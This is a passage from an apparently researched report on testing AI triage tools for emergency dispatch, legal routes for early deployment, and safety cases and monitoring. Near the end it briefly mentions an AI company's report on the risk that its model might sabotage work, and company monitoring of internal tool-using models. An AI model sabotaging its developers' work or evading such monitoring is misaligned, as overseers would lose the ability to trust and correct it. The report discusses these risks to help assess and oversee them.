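Little other strong evidence exists for dispatch. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 journal studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, and these two were the only randomised trials. In 11 of the studies, researchers developed a model from past records, but none of them validated it on independent outside data or checked its calibration.

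### Emergency departments and chatbots

Some studies in emergency departments are much larger, but their results are harder to interpret. iatroX, a software vendor, summarises one from the journal *NEJM AI* that covered 174,648 visits at three sites. After the sites introduced an AI-informed triage tool, staff identified 83.1% of patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%. The median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 to 8 minutes. Other changes in the same period, such as extra nurses, may explain part of the gain.

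*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger benefit in a study that randomly assigned 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage or one of two standard methods. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester Triage System. This is surprising because triage mainly changes the order in which patients receive care. The confidence interval is also so narrow that, with 6,000 patients in each group and no statistical adjustment, it would imply that about 6% of the Manchester group died in the department, an extremely high rate for ordinary emergency patients. Other hospitals should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

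Small studies can leave out the most urgent patients. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with doctors on 138 patients in Riyadh. The study excluded patients who needed immediate resuscitation, so it can't show how often ChatGPT would miss them.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, recommending more urgent care than needed, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public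 Fall Short*.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% to 33 of 64 answers about only four cases. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack are much weaker evidence than 16 different patients. The test also made the chatbot pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The researchers gave the same four cases to six other models. Under-triage was 17% when the models received the original wording and answered with a letter, and 50% when they received ordinary patient messages and answered in their own words. In each of those free-text failures, the model advised same-day care, which counted as too slow on the scale.

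The format could also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. The 52% figure is still a good reason to investigate, but a poor estimate of how often the product fails. Same-day care may still be too late for a severe asthma attack, so a better format would not make every answer recommending it safe.

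A person using a chatbot may also do worse than the chatbot alone. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which members of the public who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than those who did not.

*Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates for standard triage in hospitals. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, gives much lower rates for tools that patients use before seeing a doctor.

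| Triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools in primary care | 2% to 17.2% of assessments | 8% to 29% of assessments |
| ChatGPT Health on written cases | 52% of emergencies | 65% of non-urgent cases |
| Standard triage in emergency departments | 14.5% to 33% for errors of both kinds together | Included in the figure for under-triage |

These rates are not comparable, because some are shares of all patients and others are shares of the urgent or non-urgent ones. The call-risk model's 20 missed patients are 10% of critical calls but 0.2% of all calls, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure. A centre should ask suppliers what share of critical patients their system under-triages.

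None of the studies in the primary care review reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage, but this is limited evidence of safety. Even if researchers had followed up every patient in a study of 877 assessments, finding no such event would rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

### A test plan for the call-risk model

In a surge, moving one caller up the list moves others down. A model that raised every caller's priority would reduce measured under-triage but would not get an ambulance to anybody sooner. The centre therefore has to measure how long critical patients wait, as well as how many of them the model flags. The criteria below are again invented.

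| Condition | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surge | Show dispatchers the ranking on a random half of surge shifts | Critical patients wait at least three minutes less on average, and no group of patients waits longer because of poor sound or language |
| Extreme surge | Replay the busiest night on record at twice its call volume | An estimate within ten seconds for 99% of calls, and a usable list without the model if it stops |
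| Poor audio | Replay the same critical calls with and without added noise and gaps | The whole confidence interval for the fall in sensitivity lies below ten percentage points |
| Other languages | Compare critical callers who need an interpreter with those who do not | Sensitivity within five points of that for other callers |

The audio test is efficient because it uses the same calls twice, first with clear sound and then with added noise. Suppose the model flags 180 of 200 critical calls when the sound is clear. With added noise, it misses 14 of those but flags four it had missed, for a total of 170. Sensitivity falls by five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to nine, so the model passes.

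Added noise cannot reproduce everything about a bad line, such as callers repeating themselves and dispatchers asking shorter questions. During its silent trial, the centre should also collect real calls with poor sound and check them separately.

Testing the system on callers who speak other languages takes longer. If 5% of critical callers need an interpreter, one centre receives ten such calls a month. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 139 calls, or 14 months. Ten centres could collect them in about six weeks. Translating old calls would reveal gross failures sooner, but a translator tends to tidy up the caller's words. A live interpreter may also say "he has a pain in his chest" where most callers in the training data said "my chest hurts".

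Until the results are in, dispatchers can rank these callers without the model. The centre then has to check that these callers don't wait longer, because a dispatcher in a hurry may deal first with the callers who already have a number beside their names.

### Legal routes for an unproven system

A centre that has completed this plan is ready for ordinary surges. If a new disease appears before the centre completes the plan, or makes the results out of date, the centre may need special permission to use the model.

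In the United States, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation for a medical product once the government has declared an emergency that justifies it. According to FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the agency must conclude that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no approved alternative is adequate and available. The FDA has acknowledged that "may be effective" requires less evidence than normal approval (quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). The declarations concern specific threats, so a busy winter would not be enough. For example, FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists an August 2025 declaration for the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly.

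Article 46 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The authority may do this only for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment "without undue delay". The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including accuracy and human oversight. Unlike the American route, which accepts weaker evidence, Article 46 postpones the formal procedure.

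The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46* mentions an even faster route for civil protection authorities in urgent situations. They may start using the system and request permission during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the outputs, but this can't undo sending an ambulance to the wrong patient. A dispatch centre won't need Article 46 until the Act's high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. If the call-risk model counts as a medical device, the centre must rely on the exceptions in EU device law instead.

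The World Health Organization's framework for unproven treatments is ethical guidance and does not give legal permission to use them. It originated in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and the current version dates from 2022. Its conditions were written for drugs, but most suit software well.

| | US emergency use authorisation | EU Article 46 | WHO framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The government has declared an emergency | Exceptional reasons, such as protecting life | No proven option exists, and a trial cannot start at once |
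| Evidence | The product may be effective, and its benefits outweigh its risks | The system meets the Act's requirements, though the formal assessment is incomplete | Preliminary data support it, and experts judge the balance of benefit and risk favourable |
| Who decides | The FDA | A national market surveillance authority | National authorities and an ethics committee |
| What must follow | The authorisation ends with the emergency, unless the FDA revokes it sooner | The provider completes the assessment | Users monitor the results, share them quickly and move to a trial as soon as possible |

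The WHO's condition about trials is the hardest for a dispatch centre to meet, because a centre that can randomise its shifts can rarely claim that a trial is impossible. Drug trials are harder to start because they need supplies, laboratories and months of preparation.

### What happened to prediction models for COVID-19

The covid-19 pandemic showed how unreliable evidence can be when researchers produce it in a hurry. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues published *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* in 2020 and updated this review until 2022. The final version covers 606 new models or tests of existing models that predict who will catch the disease or how patients will fare. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of them at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and only 29 at low risk.

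The most common faults were samples that were too small (67%) and poor or incomplete evaluation of the model's performance (56%). A model with a high risk of bias may still be good, but its reported accuracy is probably too high. Even in studies at low risk of bias, c-statistics ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers developed a model, but only from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on outside data.

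The researchers also did not publish the underlying equation for 69% of the new models, so another hospital couldn't rebuild and check them. Yet 42% came as a web calculator, scoring chart or other convenient tool, so a doctor could easily use a model that nobody had properly tested.

Researchers did some good work quickly. Five models, including the PRIEST score and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. The last search was in February 2021, so these studies came out within about a year of the pandemic's start. A service facing a new disease would do better to help test a few promising models than to develop its own.

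### Deploy now or test first

Suppose a service thinks there is a 70% chance that a model helps, which would be worth 10 units of benefit a month, and a 30% chance that it does harm, which would cost 20 units a month. The crisis will last 24 months, and a perfectly informative test takes six. The expected values are:

- Deploy now, and detect and stop any harm after one month: 0.7 × 10 × 24 − 0.3 × 20 × 1 = 162
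- Test first, and deploy only if the model helps: 0.7 × 10 × 18 = 126
- Deploy now, and never detect the harm: 0.7 × 10 × 24 − 0.3 × 20 × 24 = 24

Deploying now is either the best choice or the worst, depending on how quickly the service would notice harm. Each month of undetected harm means an average loss of 6 units, so deploying now is better than testing first only if the service would stop a harmful model within seven months. If the service would notice either after one month or never, deploying now is better only if the chance of noticing is at least 74%.

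The 70% matters just as much, and the record of COVID-19 models suggests that it may be too optimistic for a model built in a few weeks. The table adds a more pessimistic case and a compromise in which the service uses the model on a random half of shifts for six months, then on all shifts if it helps.

| Strategy | 70% chance that the model helps | 30% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy on all shifts, stop harm after one month | 162 | 58 |
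| Deploy on half of shifts, stop harm after one month | 144 | 56 |
| Test first | 126 | 54 |
| Deploy on all shifts, never detect harm | 24 | −264 |

If the chance of helping is 30%, starting early gains at most 4 units over testing first and could lose more than 300. The service would need to be about 99% sure of noticing harm.

Could a dispatch centre notice within a month that a triage model is harming patients? About 50 critical patients wait in its queue each month. Suppose 20% of them normally die, and a harmful model raises this to 30%. An epidemic also changes the death rate, so the centre has to use the model on only half of its shifts and compare the death rates of patients on shifts with and without it.

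With 25 patients in each group, the centre would expect five deaths without the model and seven or eight with it. A standard statistical test would detect this harm only about 20% of the time. Ten centres together would have 250 patients in each group and would expect 50 deaths without the model and 75 with it, which gives them about an 83% chance of detecting the harm. This is enough in the optimistic case but not in the pessimistic one. These figures slightly understate the chance of detection because later months would add evidence, but a single centre that launches the model on every shift and watches for problems is still closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

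The calculation does not account for the fact that no real test is perfectly informative and a false alarm can stop a good model. A 10% chance of wrongly stopping a helpful model after a month would reduce the value of deploying on all shifts from 162 to about 146. The calculation also omits the risk that people may keep using a model despite new evidence against it, especially if they have publicly promised that it will save lives.

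### What must be in place before an early start

An early start is defensible if the service has the following in place on the first day:

1. **Evidence from the present crisis.** The model has run silently on at least several days of current calls, and staff have traced the first outcomes. This takes little time and can reveal gross failures, such as a model that misses half of the patients with the new disease.
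2. **A comparison group.** The software chooses at random which shifts use the model.
3. **Enough patients to detect harm.** Several centres use the same version and combine their results every week.
4. **Authority to stop.** A named person at each centre can switch the model off at once, and the centres have agreed beforehand what result will make them do so.
5. **A working alternative.** Dispatchers can rank callers without the model, which they do on half of their shifts anyway.
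6. **Legal permission with an end date.** When it expires, the model must meet the normal standard or go.

Under these conditions, the call-risk model could start advising on staffing early, since managers see each day whether a shift was short of nurses and can correct the next one. It could start ranking callers on half of the shifts if enough centres took part, preferably with a limit on how long anyone can wait at the bottom of the list. Automatic dispatch should not begin in a crisis, because a mistake would affect patients before anybody could stop it, and the dispatchers who could take over would already be overloaded.

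Centres can prepare most of the list years in advance, before anyone knows what the next crisis will be. They can connect their call records to hospital outcomes, agree on a protocol and get ethical approval. If this cut the test from six months to two, testing first would be worth 154 in the optimistic case, and starting on half of the shifts would be worth 158. The service would then gain very little by using an untested model on patients.

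## Write one safety case for several uses and keep it current

A safety case is an argument, together with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A dispatch centre that has finished its tests may have results from old records, a silent trial, a pilot and several other centres, but somebody still has to make that argument from them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The aerospace, car and health industries now use it too.

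### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a hospital writes a safety case for using the call-risk model to plan its shifts.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The statement that the whole case supports | Version 4 of the model is acceptably safe for two trained planners to use when they write next week's roster |
| Context | The users, place and conditions | One hospital, where planners also look at last year's admissions |
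| Sub-claims | Smaller statements that together support the top claim | The estimates add up to roughly the right number of critically ill patients |
| Evidence | Test results and records | Forecast and actual numbers for 200 past shifts |
| Assumptions | What the authors rely on without showing it | The hospital will keep its present rules for admitting people to intensive care |
| Recorded doubts | Reasons why the argument may be wrong, with a response to each | The 200 shifts included no severe flu outbreak, so managers keep agency nurses in reserve |

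Whoever writes the safety case also has to explain how each piece of evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI because it connects a claim about cyberattacks to test results with no argument in between. If the hospital left out the argument too, it could support the sub-claim about totals with a high c-statistic, and readers might not notice that this statistic provides no evidence about totals.

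Many authors draw the safety argument as a diagram, often in Goal Structuring Notation. Safety engineers call recorded doubts about the argument "defeaters". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes general templates for recording defeaters and for rating confidence in the evidence.

### Why a new use is a new claim

"The call-risk model is safe" is too vague to be true or false. The same estimates might do no harm when planners use them but kill somebody when a hurried dispatcher does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, therefore include a type of claim that holds only within stated limits, such as certain data and certain users. In robotics, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly ties every claim to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment, and warns against assuming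 that evidence remains valid after a material change.

A claim that a system is "acceptably safe" also needs a limit or something to compare the system with. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI, and found that authors often called a system "no worse" than another without defining a threshold or establishing how safe the other system was.

### A shared core and a part for each use

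The six uses of the call-risk model need six top claims, but some sub-claims are the same for all of them. The authors can put these in a shared core:

- **Data quality.** Analysts traced the outcomes of at least 99% of the test calls.
- **Software integrity.** The installed program is the version that the supplier tested. It gives the same estimates as before for 1,000 stored calls, and it keeps working at peak call volume.
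- **Measured accuracy.** The core gives sensitivity, specificity and calibration on 19,250 calls, with confidence intervals, results at several thresholds and separate results for the main groups of callers.

The core should contain measurements but no judgements about whether the system is accurate enough, because the accuracy needed differs by use. The supplier can therefore write most of the core, and each organisation can write the part for its own use. The limits below are invented.

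| Use | Users | Threshold | Fallback | Acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave study | Researchers | None: they add up the estimates | Hospital and death records | Sensitivity differs by at most two points between hot and cool days |
| Pilot | Dispatchers on a quarter of shifts | 5%, and only to raise a priority | The dispatcher's own priority | Urgent patients wait less than a minute longer on average |
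| Staffing advice | Two trained planners | None: they add up the estimates | Last year's admissions | At least a quarter fewer understaffed shifts than with the fallback |
| Ambulance stations | Ministry analysts | None: they add up the estimates | A map of past emergencies | Each district's corrected total is within 10% of the number in hospital and death records |
| Automatic dispatch | Dispatchers, only for calls that the model hands over | 5% to send an ambulance | Dispatchers take over within a minute | Dangerous failures in under 0.1% of critical calls |
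| Ranking in a surge | Any dispatcher on duty | The cut-off for the lowest priority group | Dispatchers' own ranking | At most 0.2% of critical patients stay in the lowest group after the dispatcher's choice |

Sharing a core saves work, but a mistake in the core affects every case that uses it. If analysts had recorded deaths at home as recoveries, all six cases would be wrong. Each organisation should check a sample of the core for itself, and its contract should require the supplier to announce any change to the core before installing it.

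### From staffing advice to ranking callers

Suppose the hospital has used the staffing advice safely for a year, and the dispatch centre now wants to use the same version to rank callers during a surge. The centre has to review the whole safety argument as well as the test results.

| Part of the staffing case | Verdict for ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software integrity | Stands | The version and the computers are the same, though the link to the dispatch screen needs its own test |
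| Data quality | Needs a check | A shortage of intensive care beds changes which patients count as critical |
| Measured accuracy | Needs a check | Analysts must recalculate it for adults who had to wait |
| Assumption that errors cancel out | Fails | Overestimating one patient's risk does not help another whose risk the model underestimates |
| Assumption that users have days to question an estimate | Fails | Dispatchers have less than a minute |
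| Fallback to last year's admissions | Fails | Old totals cannot show which patient is sickest |
| Doubts that the hospital judged harmless | All need a new answer | The harm depends on the use |

The check on data quality is easy to overlook. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) warns that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. The call-risk model has a similar weakness if analysts count patients as critical only when they die or enter intensive care. During a surge, a patient who needs intensive care may be placed on an ordinary ward because no intensive care bed is free, and a correct warning would then be counted as a false alarm. Analysts can avoid this by also counting patients referred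 to intensive care who did not get a bed.

Doubts that were minor in an earlier use can become serious too. Suppose the model underestimates the risk for callers who need an interpreter and places five of the ten critical ones each month in the lowest group. The hospital could reasonably judge this harmless, because five patients are only 2.5% of its monthly total of 200. In a surge, those five might wait at the bottom of the list.

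Each new claim in the safety case has to be checked against doubts specific to it. When dispatchers are hurried, the model's own failure rate has to stay below about 0.22%, and showing this requires 1,347 critical calls without a failure. Suppose the centre has these calls, all from a silent trial. A reviewer then points out that dispatchers had already sent ambulances to three-quarters of the callers, so only about 337 calls involved the kind of patient the model would rank. With no failures, 337 calls can rule out only rates above about 0.9%, which is four times the limit.

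The centre could respond by collecting more evidence. Ten centres together would have about 500 critical patients a month who had to wait, so they could collect 1,347 cases in under three months. The centre could also add a safeguard, such as calling back everyone in the lowest group within 15 minutes, and show how many dangerous failures the calls catch. Or it could make a smaller claim and use the model only to move patients up from the dispatcher's ranking, though it would still have to check how much longer the other patients wait.

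### How published frameworks handle a change of use

Lee and colleagues offer reusable patterns for common problems, including one for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting evidence is a controlled update procedure, no significant decline compared with the previous version or another system, live measurements within preset limits, and a record of who approved the update. This pattern works well for a new version in the same use, but it gives little support to a new use such as ranking callers, which the previous version may never have done. That use would need a new claim and a comparison of the model's rankings with dispatchers' own.

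A completed template can still rest on weak evidence. In Lee and colleagues' example, a government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model, GPT-4o. On 200 artificial tenders, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse. If these figures are shares of tenders, the difference is less than one tender. The acceptance limit of 5% would also have allowed more inconsistency than the two people showed. Consistency also doesn't show that the reviews are correct, because both reviewers can overlook the same flaw.

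With AMLAS, a method from the University of York, teams build the safety case in six stages as they develop the model. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses in health care, cars and aerospace. The first stage of AMLAS requires a description of the setting, which for a cancer-screening system includes how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output. Moving a system from planners to hurried dispatchers would therefore change this description, and the team would have to reconsider everything that follows from it. Teams must also repeat the last stage, deployment, for every update.

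AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that somebody has already set the right safety requirements for it. If the centre kept the hospital's requirement that the estimates add up correctly, a team could complete all six AMLAS stages and produce a sound argument that the component meets the wrong requirement.

York's BIG argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues published in 2025, covers the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Safety case writers consider safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical argument to the social one, and build on established safety practice. For the surge ranking, they would have to justify who waits longer as well as how many patients benefit. This is the best of these frameworks for noticing what a new use changes, but it takes more work and doesn't determine how many minutes of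 waiting a gain in fairness is worth.

Dynamic safety cases connect claims to live measurements. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and others in which each important claim has a "safety performance indicator". If the indicator leaves its agreed range, the claim no longer has support and somebody must revise the case. Such a system could detect a gradual decline sooner than a yearly review, but only in the things it measures. For example, the hospital might track its forecast error, which could stay normal even if dispatchers began using the model to rank callers. It would help to track how the model is used as well, such as by counting the estimates opened from a dispatch screen.

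A centre can combine these methods, using AMLAS for the shared core, BIG for the part specific to each use, and live indicators to help keep both current. A person still needs to notice when the use has changed.

### Internal use and public release at AI companies

Companies that build general-purpose AI models have a similar problem, because their employees often use a model before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

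OpenAI's protections differ by stage. During research, when the company is less certain how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolated computers and monitoring, and it believes that training its most advanced models without live internet access is responsible. Once employees or the public use a model for practical work, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. It monitors all internal uses where a model can operate tools. It has also introduced safety cases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

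OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets requirements by model capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that the company would revise the framework.

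OpenAI had considered internal deployments and advanced training runs to be its riskiest work, because they can combine a capable model with access to tools and sensitive systems. Since internal use is not automatically the safer stage, the safety case for a test of the call-risk model should list what the model can access as well as who uses it.

Since February, Anthropic's policy has instead required Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). A later revision covers updates about individual models between reports. This approach can reveal risks that add up across models, but it may make it harder to see which evidence supports which use.

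In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Other organisations could likewise gather the evidence required for the stricter side of a boundary when nobody can tell which side a system is on.

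A safety case also has to define the harm it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*. A reader who applied a conclusion from one document under the other could be wrong about what OpenAI had ruled out.

### What to monitor and when to withdraw the system

Once dispatchers start ranking callers with the model, the centre should store the input, the model version, the cut-offs, the estimate, the dispatcher's choice and the time of each decision, and later add the patient's outcome. Hawkins and colleagues also require an "erroneous behaviour log", which lists the wrong inputs and outputs the team expects so that the team can plan a response. For example, if the line is silent, the software might show no estimate and pass the call to a dispatcher.

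Each measure should be linked to a claim. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed connected claims to monitoring and to decisions about the system. The limits in this table are again invented.

| Claim | Measure | Review if | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical patients rarely stay in the lowest group | Number who do | It happens once | It happens twice in three months |
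| Estimates match outcomes | Actual critical patients in a month, divided by the predicted number | Below 0.7 or above 1.3 | Above 1.5 |
| Dispatchers still use their own judgement | Share of rankings they change | It halves within three months | Reviewers find that dispatchers accept obvious mistakes |
| Calls resemble the test calls | Share with poor sound or an interpreter | Twice the share in the test | Tests show that the model misses many of these patients |
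| Estimates arrive in time | Share that arrive within ten seconds | Below 99% in an hour | Below 90% in an hour |
| People use the model only as approved | Screen and account behind each request | Any other use appears | The centre cannot stop the other use |

The limits have to allow for chance. With about 50 critical patients waiting each month, a failure rate of 0.2% would mean one case every ten months on average. Two or more cases would occur in a given three-month period less than 4% of the time. If the true rate were 2%, this would happen about 80% of the time. Having too many sensitive alarms would also be a problem, because staff might stop taking them seriously. If each of the six measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, the centre would have at least one in about a quarter of months.

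Some faults need a response before anybody knows what happened to the patients. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that continuing is safe. A dispatch centre could use the same rule with a limit of five minutes.

The duty manager should be able to suspend the model at any hour without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require both the manager who accepts the remaining risk on the centre's behalf and a reviewer who does not work for the supplier or the project. The supplier should be able to withdraw a faulty version from all its customers at once, after warning them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can also be dangerous, for instance when a robot is carrying a load. If the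 model is suspended during a surge, dispatchers immediately need a usable list of waiting patients to replace its ranking.

The centre then updates the case with results from use. After six months, it might have followed another 300 critical patients who had to wait, and the model might have placed none of them in the lowest group. Together with the earlier 337, these patients would let the centre rule out failure rates above about 0.5%, down from 0.9%.

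That works only if the version and cut-offs stay the same. If the supplier installed a new version every month, the centre would never have more than about 50 such patients for any version. Accepting fewer updates would be reasonable for a use where mistakes can kill.

### Criticisms of safety cases

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, largely because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. BAE Systems, which analysed the hazards, had left about 40% of them open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer.

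Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases". They see a danger of similar "paper safety" in much of the work on advanced AI, because developers often write the argument after building the model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it got through its tests without crashing. Habli also helped to develop AMLAS, so the paper's preference for established safety methods is unsurprising, but its point about timing is sound. A dispatch centre that buys a finished model can't change how the supplier built it, but the centre can ask for the supplier's hazard log, the running list of dangers and the response to each, and check that the early entries date from before the final tests.

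Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the more basic objection in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have analysts start by looking for ways the system could cause harm. In the silent trial with 1,347 critical calls, for example, an author who wanted approval could count the calls, find no failures and stop there, while someone trying to show that the ranking was dangerous would ask which callers made those calls.

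The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases can harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This seems right, since results without an argument would have hidden the problem with the 1,347 calls just as well. But the reply describes how safety cases should work, and Nimrod showed that they can fall short of this in practice.

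There is also little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, partly because major accidents are rare. If an industry has one every ten years on average, it would have to go about 30 years without one before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if safety cases halved the accident rate, the industry would have only a 22% chance of going that long without one. Companies also change their equipment, training and rules over that time, so nobody could be sure what had reduced accidents. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that safety cases fail, but a centre should not treat having one as proof of safety.

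### What can make a safety case more reliable

Defenders of safety cases recommend independent challenge, but independence is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which approved the work without having read BAE's reports. Reviewers need time, access to the raw results and enough knowledge to question them. It also matters who chooses the reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to appoint the company's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes outside review as an aim, and the company removes some sensitive details from the reports it publishes.

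Written counter-arguments are a direct way to address Leveson's objection. A dispatch centre could pay somebody to write the opposite case, that the model is too dangerous to rank callers, and require an answer to each point before approval. Any point without a good answer should stay in the final document, where the duty manager can see it. This is better than asking the people who wrote the safety case to list their own doubts, because they may choose ones that are easy to answer.

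Giving a regulator the power to reject a safety case changes its authors' incentives most, because they have to convince somebody who gains nothing from approving it. Under British rules from 1992, operators of offshore oil and gas installations must produce safety cases and get the regulator to accept them. OpenAI reviews safety internally, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, which is a weaker check. A dispatch centre with no such regulator could give another ambulance service the power to reject its case. Either reviewer can still approve a bad case, especially if the reviewer relies on the authors to explain the technology.

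A centre could test its reviewers before relying on them by planting ten known faults in a copy of the case, such as a threshold from an older version or test calls from the wrong group of patients, and counting how many they find. If they find only two, their approval is very weak evidence that the case is sound. Researchers could use the same method to fill some of the gap in the evidence. They could give some teams a safety case and others only the test results, then compare how many faults each group finds.
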